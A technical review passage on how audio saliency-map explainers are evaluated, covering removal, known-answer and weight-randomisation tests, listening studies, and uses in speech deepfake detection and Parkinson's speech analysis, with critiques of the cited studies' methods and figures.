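The way an explainer divides time had a large effect in a test on speech. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) explained the output of a system that transcribes speech as phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The recordings were of 630 people speaking the same sentence, and came from TIMIT, a collection in which linguists have marked where each phoneme starts and ends. For every phoneme in the output, the explainer silenced parts of the recording and noted whether the phoneme was still transcribed. The known cause of each phoneme was the stretch of sound that the linguists had assigned to it.

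Wu and colleagues compared three versions of LIME. The basic version masks the linguists' segments anywhere in the recording. LIME-WS masks only segments within a short window, and LIME-TS also uses a window but replaces the linguists' segments with equal pieces of 70 milliseconds. The linguists' segments last 78 milliseconds on average, so the pieces are about the same size. The table gives the share of phonemes for which the right segment was among the top one, three or five:

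| Explainer | Division of time | Top one | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Linguists' segments | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIME-WS | Linguists' segments | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LIME-TS | Equal pieces of 70 ms | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

A random ranking would put the right segment among the top five at most 16% of the time, so all three versions contain real information. Restricting the masks to a window helps because distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme, and masking them mainly adds noise to the estimate. The size of this benefit is a little uncertain because the paper describes the window in one place as sliding across the recording and in another as lying around the phoneme of interest. If the window lies around the phoneme, the explainer receives part of the answer in advance.

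The jump from LIME-WS to LIME-TS is surprising, because one would expect expert-drawn boundaries to work better than arbitrary ones. Wu and colleagues point out that their scoring favours LIME-TS. Nearly 40% of the linguists' segments overlap more than one of the equal pieces, usually two, and the explanation counts as correct if any of those pieces ranks high enough.

That can't account for the whole difference. Even if the more generous rule turned every one of those 40% into a success and the success rate for the rest stayed at 0.49, the top-one score would be about 0.69, well short of 0.86. Equal lengths may also help. Some of the linguists' segments are very short, and silencing one may leave enough of the phoneme's sound in its neighbours for the system to recognise it anyway. Scoring LIME-TS only on phonemes that fall within a single piece would separate the two effects. The result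 still suggests that users without expert boundaries, which is nearly all users, lose nothing by cutting speech into equal pieces of a suitable length.

Basic LIME ranked the right segment first for 42% of the phonemes in men's recordings and 35% in women's. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, in which 70% of the speakers were men. This imbalance could make the maps less accurate for women. It could also make the system rely more on the surrounding sounds to recognise women's phonemes, in which case a faithful map would give less weight to the linguists' segment. Either would lower the score, so the test can't distinguish between them.

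### Real speech and its synthetic copy

Nobody can annotate a deepfake by listening for the moment that sounds fake, since the evidence may be inaudible and spread over the whole recording. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, derive the known answer from pairs of recordings instead. One is real speech. The other is the same speech after a vocoder, the component of a speech synthesiser that generates the final waveform, has reconstructed it. The words and the timing match, so the difference between the two time-frequency representations shows where the vocoder left traces. (In a related test, recordings that are only partly synthetic supply the answer, as in Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*)

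Established explainers such as SHAP and LRP matched these differences poorly. The researchers then trained a diffusion model, a network that generates its output by gradually removing noise, to predict the differences using only the synthetic recording. On two collections of vocoded speech, its maps matched the differences better than those of the established explainers.

The comparison favors the diffusion model, which learned from the same kind of reference that the test uses. A more basic problem is that the reference describes the recordings, not the detector. If a vocoder leaves traces in three frequency bands and a detector uses only one of them, a faithful map highlights that band and misses two-thirds of the reference. The diffusion model would ideally highlight all three bands, and it would presumably do so for any detector, because its training target comes from the recordings.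 Such a map helps an examiner find the traces of synthesis, but it does not explain why a particular detector flagged the recording.

Later work has used such pairs on a larger scale. *GRIDEX* (2026) builds on VocV4, one of the two collections in the diffusion study, and provides 20,512 spectrograms with three explanations each, 61,536 in total. Each explanation is tied to a region, and together they are meant to link every claim about a recording to a place in the spectrogram. This makes a claim easier for an examiner to check against the sound, but again does not establish that a detector used that region.

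### When the annotated event is not what the classifier used

All these tests can penalise a faithful map. Suppose annotators mark two one-second barks in the ten-second garden clip, and the classifier relies entirely on the first. A faithful map gives importance to the ten segments of that bark and zero to the other 90. The second bark's segments tie with the background, so the AUC is 0.75. A map that highlights both barks scores 1.0, although half of what it highlights has no influence on the decision.

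The drum task has the same weakness, even though its annotations are exact. Every sequence contains ten hits, so a classifier could find the number of kicks by counting the snares, toms and cymbals and subtracting from ten. A faithful map would then highlight everything except the kicks and score close to zero. The classifier in the benchmark probably doesn't count this way, because the AUC for the shortened kicks is near-perfect.

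High scores are therefore more informative than low ones. A low score could mean that the explainer failed or that the classifier used something unexpected. A map is less likely to pick out the kicks among other drums, or one word among many, if the classifier isn't using them. But a map that simply showed loudness might also score well when the event is much louder than its surroundings, as with barks. Bolaños and colleagues compare their explainers only with chance, but a loudness map would be easy to add to the benchmark. It would probably do poorly on the keyword and drum tasks, where the present results are most convincing.

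The 2026 study of shortcuts measures whether the classifier depends on the supposed cause, which reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The applause classifier's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.87 without laughter, so it used laughter for some clips but could recognise many others without it. The drop in recall does not show how much each sound contributed to the decision on a single clip that contains both, so it cannot show whether a map that highlights only the applause is wrong.

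## Tests that alter the classifier and check whether the map follows

Researchers can also test a map without knowing what it should highlight. They replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and run the explainer again on the same recording. The classifier can no longer tell a dog from a car. If the map barely changes, it didn't depend on what the classifier had learned, so it can't explain how the trained classifier reached its decision.

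Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a photograph. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, but its output can look like a convincing saliency map because many edges belong to the object that the classifier names. The audio equivalent would be a program that marks the loud parts of a spectrogram.

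### Randomising an image network layer by layer

The main version of the test is called cascading randomisation:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Give the output layer random weights, compute the map again, and measure its similarity to the original.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.

Another version randomises one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to show which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues applied both versions to Inception v3, a network for photographs that they randomised in 17 steps, and to smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothes. They measured similarity with SSIM, a comparison of edges, and Spearman's rank correlation, which they calculated once on signed values and once on absolute values. To see how unrelated maps would score, they compared random noise with the gradient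 maps of 50 images. The average scores were within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. For one X-ray, the Guided Backprop maps from a trained network and a completely random one were almost impossible to tell apart.

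The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from a reference, so the shape of the input remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random. In AudioMNIST's padded recordings, gradient times input gives the padding no importance whatever the weights are, so that part of the map would be the same before and after randomisation.

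Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, but Guided Backprop gave positive importance to most of the digit.

### L-MAC and Grad-CAM on an environmental sound classifier

Paissan and colleagues ran cascading randomisation on CNN14, the classifier from their removal tests. They print maps for one clip, in which L-MAC's map and those of two fine-tuned versions lost their focus as more layers became random, while Grad-CAM's hardly changed. L-MAC's SSIM similarity to its original map dropped quickly once the randomisation reached the fifth convolutional block, while Grad-CAM's stayed practically unchanged. They don't state how many clips the SSIM curve covers.

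L-MAC was very likely to pass this test because of its design. A classifier with random weights produces internal signals that L-MAC's decoder never processed during training, so the mask would probably change whether or not it had been faithful. The same decoder would also pass if it were trained to pick out the loudest sound and ignore the classifier's decision.

The decoder also doesn't receive the classifier's final output. If only the output layer has random weights, the classifier may label the garden clip "car", but L-MAC will produce exactly the same mask. With a mixing weight of 0, LMAC-TD's mask would stay the same even if all of the classifier's weights were randomised, unless someone retrained the decoder.

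Grad-CAM's result is harder to interpret, because Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test on images. Even in that test, its SSIM stayed high, close to that of the two explainers that failed. The audio result rests on one printed example and SSIM, the measure on which Grad-CAM had already looked insensitive. Rank correlations for the same audio maps would show how much of the result is due to SSIM.

A Grad-CAM map can also stay the same because the feature maps it combines resemble one another. Suppose two feature maps have the values 0, 4, 1 and 0, 3, 1 at three moments, with the bark at the second. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give a combined map of 0, 5.5, 1.5. Random weights of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0, 3.5, 1.1. Dividing each combined map by its largest value gives 0, 1, 0.27 and 0, 1, 0.31, which would look identical on a screen.

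A test on a single classifier can show that Grad-CAM's maps are sometimes insensitive to an audio network's weights, but not how often. Another network, layer or set of training sounds could give a different result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that the same explainer can behave very differently when the network and the task change.

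### Noisy maps get good scores

Binder and colleagues noticed that randomisation tests and removal tests rank explainers differently. On photographs, Guided Backprop did worse than three gradient methods in the randomisation test. In the removal test, which replaced the highlighted patches with blurred ones, Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP did much better than those three methods. Similarly, Grad-CAM on CNN14 came second in most of the removal scores but failed the randomisation test.

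One cause is the way SSIM treats noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, two identical maps get a factor of 1, and two unrelated noise maps get about 0.009. An explainer that ignored the classifier and drew new noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which helps gradient methods in this test. Several members of the team also helped develop LRP, one of the methods that scores badly, but anyone can check this calculation.

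A simple control would be to run the method twice on the unaltered classifier and compare the maps. In the 2020 sweep on photographs, LIME's average SSIM for the standard networks fell below 0.6 when only the seed changed. A similar value after randomising the weights would therefore not show that LIME had responded to them.

This also affects a proposal by Sriram and Conati (2023). *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* criticises the 2018 test for having no pass threshold and no rule for combining results over a dataset. It counts an explainer as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99, a limit taken from a study of human ratings of image quality. By that rule, LIME's average score would count as a pass even if the classifier were unchanged. The paper allows for stricter thresholds, but the right one depends on how much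 the explainer's maps vary when the classifier stays the same.

Whether a test keeps the signs of the map's values can also change its result. If randomisation reversed the sign of every value, all the evidence for "dog" would become evidence against it, but a heat map of absolute values would look the same. Binder and colleagues cite a finding that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero after only the last layer was randomised.

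### What a randomised network keeps

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If the lower layers of a sound classifier ignore everything above 4,000 Hz, random weights in the higher layers can't make the classifier respond to those frequencies, so a faithful map will leave them dark before and after the higher layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues conclude that this test limits how much a faithful map can change, and that an explainer could improve its score further by adding noise.

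Strong signals also tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. Suppose the bark and the background have equally many activations in the last trained layer, and the bark's are at least five times as large. A theorem in the same paper shows that, if the next neuron has random weights, the probability that the background contributes more than the bark to a positive response is at most 6%. The network's answer may be meaningless, but the bark probably still drives it, and a faithful map should show that.

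Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image network of this kind, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so it was correct that the map hardly changed. Transformers such as the Audio Spectrogram Transformer also have skip connections.

Randomizing the layers from the input onward avoids part of the problem, because it destroys the learned features first. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recommend either using this order or comparing maps only after every layer is random. But even a completely random network keeps some of the input's structure. Adebayo and colleagues showed that several explainers behave like edge detectors on a network with a single random convolutional layer. On a spectrogram, they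 would presumably mark the beginnings of sounds and the outlines of harmonics.

The choice of inputs matters for a similar reason. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may both produce correct maps. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which each picture also contained an irrelevant object. In one, they added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them (here, the espresso) determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

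This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to learned weights, but the evidence consists of example maps, and the method still failed on the X-ray. A radiologist would need to know whether the map depends on the network for X-rays, which a result on espresso images doesn't establish. For audio, a clip containing only a bark would be a poor test, because any network can respond only to the bark. Clips that contain two sounds, like the mixtures in Paissan and colleagues' removal tests, would be more informative. The trained classifier should rely mostly on the sound it names, while one with random weights hasn't learned to favor that sound.

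### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues propose a version of the test that averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before measuring similarity. This should remove much of the advantage of noisy explainers, and gradient methods did score worse. However, the largest gap in SSIM between explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one image network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either this noise explains little of the gap, or averaging doesn't remove enough of the noise. On audio, the user would also have to choose a noise level, which raises the same difficulties as in SmoothGrad.

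Their other version drops similarity altogether. It sorts the values of a map into the bins of a histogram and computes the entropy:

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25, and a positive score is better for the explainer. This avoids SSIM's problem, since an explainer that always produced the same kind of noise would score about zero. But the test relies on the assumption that a random network should have a more complicated map. An explainer that produced a blank map for the random network, because it detected no evidence for any class, would get the worst possible score of −1, although a blank map may be a reasonable description of a network that has learned nothing.

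### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

A faithful map has to change when the classifier starts to use different parts of the sound. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explainer should meet. The condition applies only if randomising the weights changes which sounds the classifier responds to, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the map was wrong. Binder and colleagues accept the requirement but want researchers to use the test only to check whether an explainer passes, not to rank those that do.

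An explainer can pass the randomisation test and still produce wrong maps. Suppose a programming error shifts every map of a faithful explainer one second later, with the last second wrapping round to the beginning. The maps before and after randomisation shift by the same amount, so their rank correlation does not change and the explainer still passes, even though it now highlights the second after the bark. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a study of image classifiers, overlooks this possibility when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

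Kitłowski and colleagues found in 2026 that it is possible to change the saliency maps of audio deepfake detectors without changing the predicted label.

Replacing all the weights is a crude alteration, because nobody knows what the new map should look like. Comparing classifiers trained with and without planted coughs is more informative, because the importance should move to a known sound. An even easier test would be to put a trained classifier behind a filter that silences everything above 4,000 Hz. The filtered classifier can't use those frequencies, so any importance an explainer gives them, beyond its usual random error, is a mistake.

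## Evidence from use: listening tests, speech deepfakes and Parkinson's disease

Removal tests, known-answer tests and randomisation tests do not involve the people who are supposed to use the maps. There is much less research with people, mainly two small listening tests, some studies of deepfake detectors and some medical work. Most of it measures whether people like an explanation or can read it.

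### Rating explanations by ear

Paissan and colleagues asked 15 people to rate explanations from L-MAC and L2I on a scale from 0 to 100. The listeners saw the classifier's predicted label and were told to judge how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that class, and to consider audio quality too. Each person heard nine mixtures, four from L2I's website and five new ones. The table shows the average ratings alongside average increase (AI), the share of recordings on which the kept part raises confidence.

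| Explainer | Rating, L2I's clips | Rating, new clips | AI, in-domain | AI, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 36.3 | 60.6 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuning strength 16 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 27.1 | 37.6 |
| L-MAC, strength 16, similarity threshold 0.7 | 63.7 | 67.2 | – | 45.9 |
| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning at strength 16 raised both ratings and lowered AI. The in-domain AI values may be half what they should be, but that error would affect both versions equally, so the relative fall would still be a quarter. AI fell further on mixtures, by 38%, and this result is more relevant because the listeners rated mixtures.

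The gain in ratings is much less certain than the loss in AI. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 15 people and four clips would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, well above the 0.7-point gain on those clips. The version with the higher similarity threshold got the best ratings and kept more of its AI than the other fine-tuned version, so in these results better ratings did not always come with lower faithfulness.

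Listeners can prefer a less faithful explanation, because they were asked about the label. Suppose a classifier calls the garden clip "dog" because it detects the jingle of the dog's collar. A faithful mask keeps the jingle and removes the bark. Someone who reads "dog" and hears a jingle will probably give a low rating, and will give a high one to a clean bark that the classifier ignored. Fine-tuning moves the mask toward what listeners prefer, since its target is the clean recording. If the label is wrong, listeners can hardly answer the question, because someone who reads "car" and hears no car can't say which part of the recording is associated with cars.

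A useful control would be a source separation program that receives the recording and the label but has no access to the classifier. Its output would explain nothing about the classifier's decision, but listeners might well rate it highest.

Mancini and colleagues repeated the procedure for LMAC-TD with 19 people, nine clips and scores from 1 to 100. Listeners preferred LMAC-TD to L-MAC, its fine-tuned version and L2I when the mixing weight was 0.75 or 1. With a weight of 0, where the mask depends only on the sound, LMAC-TD did about as well as plain L-MAC. The version with weight 0 also had the lowest AI, so the ratings and AI roughly agreed. Letting the classifier's internal signals into the mask seems to have improved both, which is somewhat surprising if one expects pure source separation to sound best. But each listener gave a single score for both the match with the label and the audio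 quality, so we can't tell which of the two improved. Mancini and colleagues had also chosen the loss weights partly by listening, which gives LMAC-TD an advantage in a listening test.

### Four explainers disagree about a deepfake detector

For fake speech, even a plausible saliency map is hard to define. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the segments of recordings they suspected were synthetic, and they detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance. Such listeners can't check a map by asking whether it highlights the part that sounds fake.

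Grinberg and colleagues therefore relied on automatic tests when they studied what a deepfake detector focuses on. The detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, puts a classifier on top of a pretrained transformer that takes the waveform as input. Its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech, was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019 and 10.8% on In-The-Wild, a dataset with more realistic recordings and newer synthesis methods.

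They compared Grad-CAM, two gradient-based approximations of SHAP called DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, and a new method, Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR). GATR uses the transformer's attention maps, tables of how strongly each moment draws on every other moment. It starts with a matrix $R$ in which each moment is relevant only to itself, and updates it at every layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R, \qquad \bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

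Here $A$ is an attention map, $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to it, the plus sign discards negative values, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the layer's parallel attention maps. GATR then averages the rows of $R$, giving more weight to rows with larger gradients in the last layer, and stretches the result to the length of the waveform.

For one real recording, DeepSHAP attributed the detector's decision mainly to the pauses, and GradientSHAP attributed it to the speech. The explainers still differed when Grinberg and colleagues averaged over the whole dataset. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference input, which was 20 real utterances for DeepSHAP and zeros for GradientSHAP. Multiplying gradients by the distance from zero tends to give quiet samples little importance, which by itself would favour speech over pauses. Running both methods with both references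 would show how much of the disagreement is due to this setting.

For the removal scores, Grinberg and colleagues multiplied the waveform by each map, scaled so that its highest value was 1. In a second test, they replaced the highest-ranked 10 to 90% of moments with noise and measured the area under the curve of the detector's EER, then did the same with the lowest-ranked moments. The first value in each cell is for ASVspoof 2019 and the second for In-The-Wild:

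| Explainer | Noise in top moments (higher is better) | Noise in bottom moments (lower is better) | AI (higher) | AD (lower) | AG (higher) | Fid-In (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 26.5 | 67.5 / 60.3 | 5.7 / 30.0 | 34.2 / 44.7 | 0.95 / 0.74 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 / 42.4 | 6.7 / 18.2 | 63.2 / 60.7 | 9.4 / 26.2 | 35.2 / 47.1 | 0.96 / 0.67 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 / 39.8 | 10.6 / 23.3 | 58.9 / 59.0 | 10.6 / 26.4 | 32.8 / 47.0 | 0.88 / 0.54 |
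| GATR | 14.6 / 25.8 | 2.2 / 12.7 | 75.3 / 65.4 | 0.4 / 22.0 | 32.1 / 43.5 | 1.00 / 0.94 |

GATR is best in four of the six columns, and Grinberg and colleagues chose it by majority vote. It is best at finding moments that don't matter, but third and last at finding the ones that matter most, where GradientSHAP is best on both datasets. Maps that keep most of the sound also score well on AD and Fid-In, so a broad map could partly explain GATR's near-perfect values on ASVspoof 2019. The average size of each mask would show whether it does.

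### The partial-spoof test

The partial-spoof test uses recordings that contain both real and synthetic speech, with each stretch labelled. Grinberg and colleagues compared the average importance of the two kinds of speech, dividing each explainer's results by the largest in magnitude so that the most extreme value is 1 or −1. Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP and GATR all gave synthetic speech a 1 and real speech about −0.70, while GradientSHAP gave the reverse. Grinberg and colleagues conclude that every method except GradientSHAP assigns high importance to the synthetic stretches.

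"High" overstates the result. Importance above and below the average must cancel out over the dataset, so these two values imply that synthetic speech makes up about 41% of the audio (0.70 / 1.70). A map that ignored the sound would put about 41% of its importance there. Grad-CAM put 42% there, GATR 44%, DeepSHAP 45% and GradientSHAP 40%. The division made these small differences look like opposite extremes. The share of top-ranked moments that fell in synthetic speech separates the methods better, at 51% for GATR and 40 to 44% for the others. Even GATR's share is only ten points above chance.

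A faithful explainer can still score low here, because the detector may recognise a partly synthetic recording by the joins between real and synthetic stretches, or by something missing from the real stretches. A faithful map would then highlight the joins or the real stretches.

### From a few recordings to a dataset

Grinberg and colleagues also used GATR to check claims that earlier researchers had based on a few recordings. One claim, from a manual study of 100 random samples, was that traces of synthesis may lie in the vowels. On ASVspoof 2019, GATR ranked unstressed vowels highest for fake speech, with consonants second among the speech sounds. On In-The-Wild, all vowels were about equally important and consonants were the least important.

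For fakes, the two datasets gave opposite results for quiet speech, which includes the beginnings and ends of words. It was the most important category on ASVspoof 2019, where pauses were the least important, and the least important on In-The-Wild, where loud speech was the most important. For real recordings, pauses mattered most on both datasets, and quiet speech mattered more than louder speech. Grinberg and colleagues conclude that looking at individual utterances is good for proposing ideas, but that the ideas need to be tested separately on each dataset.

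The study's own conclusions about the detector also rest on a single explainer, the one that won the vote. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP disagreed about speech and pauses on the same data, so a different winner could have led to different findings.

### Three researchers, three detectors and 100 recordings

The closest thing to expert use of such maps is in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026). Three researchers with experience of deepfake speech spent a combined 40 hours or so on 100 recordings. They listened to each one, looked at its spectrogram, and noted what was happening where integrated gradients peaked. Staněk and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the internal frames of a pretrained speech model. They used the average frame of real speech as the reference input, rather than a frame of zeros, because zeros may be unlike anything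 the detector has processed.

The three detectors had similar error rates, but the annotators described each one differently. They then checked these descriptions by altering every recording in the test set. In one test, they replaced the pauses almost entirely with the average pause from real speech. In another, they replaced the loudest speech frames with an average of neighbouring frames.

| Detector | Main cue, according to the annotators | EER, unaltered | EER, pauses replaced | Fakes accepted at the old threshold, pauses replaced | EER, loud speech replaced |
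|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Pauses and background | 4.06% | 5.08% | 99.99% | 17.81% |
| CA-MHFA | Single phonemes | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.50% | 5.17% |
| SLS | Word boundaries and overall spectrum | 3.98% | 4.54% | 47.01% | 4.03% |

Replacing pauses moved nearly all the scores towards "real", which shows that pauses have a large effect on the score. But the EER rose by only one point, so with a new threshold AASIST could still tell fakes from real speech almost as well as before. Staněk and colleagues read the 99.99% as confirmation that AASIST depends on pauses, but most of the evidence that separates the two classes remained without the original pauses.

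The results of the test with loud speech don't fit the descriptions well. The test reduced the performance of AASIST, which supposedly relies on pauses, far more than changing the pauses did. It slightly improved the performance of CA-MHFA, which supposedly relies on phonemes. The study's explanation, which may be right but was made after the result, is that AASIST treats the edit itself as an anomaly, while CA-MHFA can use other consonants.

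The maps were more useful for finding a weakness that all three detectors shared. Many of the recordings that the detectors confidently misclassified were heavily compressed, and the annotators suspected that the detectors treated compression as a sign of synthesis. When Staněk and colleagues reduced the difference between loud and quiet passages, which imitates one effect of compression, the share of real recordings flagged as fake rose from 4–5% to 8–12%. An engineer could act on this result without trusting the maps, because the test does not depend on them.

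### Snapping a map to phonemes

A forensic examiner needs more than a highlighted region, and *GRIDEX* notes that saliency gives little information about what an artefact is. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) tried to make maps easier to read by expressing them in phonemes. A speech recogniser first estimates where each phoneme starts and ends. The program then sums or averages the map's values within each phoneme, keeps the $k$ phonemes with the highest results, and sets the mask to 1 at every frequency for their whole duration and to 0 everywhere else.

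They tested this on two classifiers, each trained to tell real speech from the output of one speech synthesiser, Tacotron2 or FastSpeech2. The table gives the FF scores:

| Synthesiser | Integrated gradients, plain | Integrated gradients, snapped to phonemes | Random phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron2 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| FastSpeech2 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Snapping raised FF several hundredfold or more, but so did choosing phonemes at random. Most of the gain comes from deleting whole stretches of sound, whereas the unsnapped map only turned down a few cells. Random phonemes are the fairer baseline, and the snapped map beat them moderately for FastSpeech2 and more clearly for Tacotron2. The exception was the plain gradient on Tacotron2, whose snapped map scored 0.015, worse than random.

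The low scores of plain maps may not mean that the maps highlight the wrong part of the audio. Gupta and colleagues trained another classifier to detect a burst of noise in speech. The map highlighted the burst, but FF was still poor because the mask left enough noise for the classifier to detect.

Snapping the map to phonemes adds two settings, which are whether to keep the map's signs or take absolute values, and whether to average or add the values within each phoneme. The best results came from keeping signs and averaging for Tacotron2, and from taking absolute values and adding for FastSpeech2. Choosing between averaging and adding can change which phoneme ranks as most important. For example, if an "s" lasts four frames with an importance of 0.9 each and a vowel lasts 20 frames with 0.3 each, averaging puts the "s" first (0.9 against 0.3), while adding puts the vowel first (6.0 against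 3.6). Adding favours long phonemes, and deleting a long phoneme in the test also removes more sound. Gupta and colleagues picked the options that gave higher FF, so the scores in the table are for a tuned method.

The reader gets a short list of speech sounds instead of a map with many bright cells. Over the whole test set, sounds such as "s" ranked high, and in the team's experience synthesisers often get these wrong. But the list can't show which frequencies mattered, and a cue at the join between two phonemes has to be assigned to one of them or both. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the phoneme maps better. It would also be useful to compare phonemes with equal slices of time, which worked at least as well as linguists' segments when Wu and colleagues explained a phoneme recogniser.

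### Maps of Parkinson's speech

Parkinson's disease affects speech early, so researchers hope a classifier could help detect it and a saliency map could show clinicians the signs. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, tested six gradient-based explainers on recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy people from Colombia. The classifier, built on the pretrained speech model HuBERT, was right 81% of the time. It takes a waveform, so the team put an inverse STFT in front of it to compute the maps on the spectrogram.

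Integrated gradients had the best AI, AD, AG and FF, but all six methods scored similarly. With only the highlighted sound left, the classifier became more confident for 65 to 79% of recordings. With the highlighted sound removed, its output hardly changed (FF between 0.001 and 0.013), which the team attributes to the classifier's small raw outputs. They conclude that the explanations agree with the classifier, but the increase in confidence is weak support for this. In their printed example, three of the explainers highlight different parts of the same spectrogram. If such different maps get similar scores, the test may not depend much on which cells a map highlights. The team could have checked this by also scoring a random mask of the same size.

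The team also combined pairs of maps by intersection, which keeps what both maps highlight, and by union, which keeps what either does. Intersections scored better the more the two maps overlapped. Unions showed no such linear trend, though they did better on average by some measures, such as AD. Intersection therefore works best when the maps already agree, which is when a user needs it least. Size may explain part of the trend, because two maps with little overlap leave almost nothing in their intersection.

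In another experiment, an auxiliary classifier learned to detect Parkinson's from the maps alone. Its accuracy was 0.89 with maps from integrated gradients, compared with 0.82 with the original spectrograms. Mancini and colleagues suggest that the maps remove distracting context, but the higher accuracy could have other causes. A map is computed from the first classifier's weights, so it can reveal that classifier's prediction. The team also trained the auxiliary classifier on part of each test set and tested it on another part. They describe this split as balanced by diagnosis but don't mention separating the speakers, so the classifier may have recognised speakers from its training data. The difference of 0.07 is also uncertain, because the standard deviations over the ten rounds of testing were 0.08 and 0.12.

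The paper is best known for concluding that the maps often give domain experts no useful information. They mostly highlighted high frequencies, perhaps because of certain phonemes. No clinician took part, so this conclusion is the team's own judgement, but a later study makes it believable. In *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025) asked three neurologists and four speech-language pathologists to listen to recordings, without any maps, and give a diagnosis and a reason. The experts mostly cited voice quality, followed by the rhythm and melody of speech. A heat map has no obvious way to show that a voice is monotonous, because monotony is a property of the whole utterance rather than of any one moment.

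Some researchers have therefore moved away from maps of the input. In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) broke a detector's internal signals into separate features and linked these to known articulation problems in Parkinson's speech. They also related one of the acoustic measures involved to the volume of the putamen, a brain region, on MRI scans. A neurologist can check a link like this more readily than a bright patch at 5,000 Hz.

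### Nobody seems to have measured decisions

Searches of preprints and of PubMed for 2025 and 2026 found no study in which clinicians or forensic analysts used audio saliency maps to make decisions. Engineers at companies may well use the maps for debugging, but companies publish little of this work.

Several medical studies come close. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), clinicians reviewed written explanations for 327 recordings. Those generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as training targets, got a mean of 4.70 for "evidence faithfulness". But this score measures whether the recording supports the explanation, not whether the classifier used that evidence, and the clinicians were told not to judge the classification itself. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), whose maps cover the words of a transcript,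 asked five doctors how they thought its reports affected diagnosis, but their answers don't measure the actual effect.

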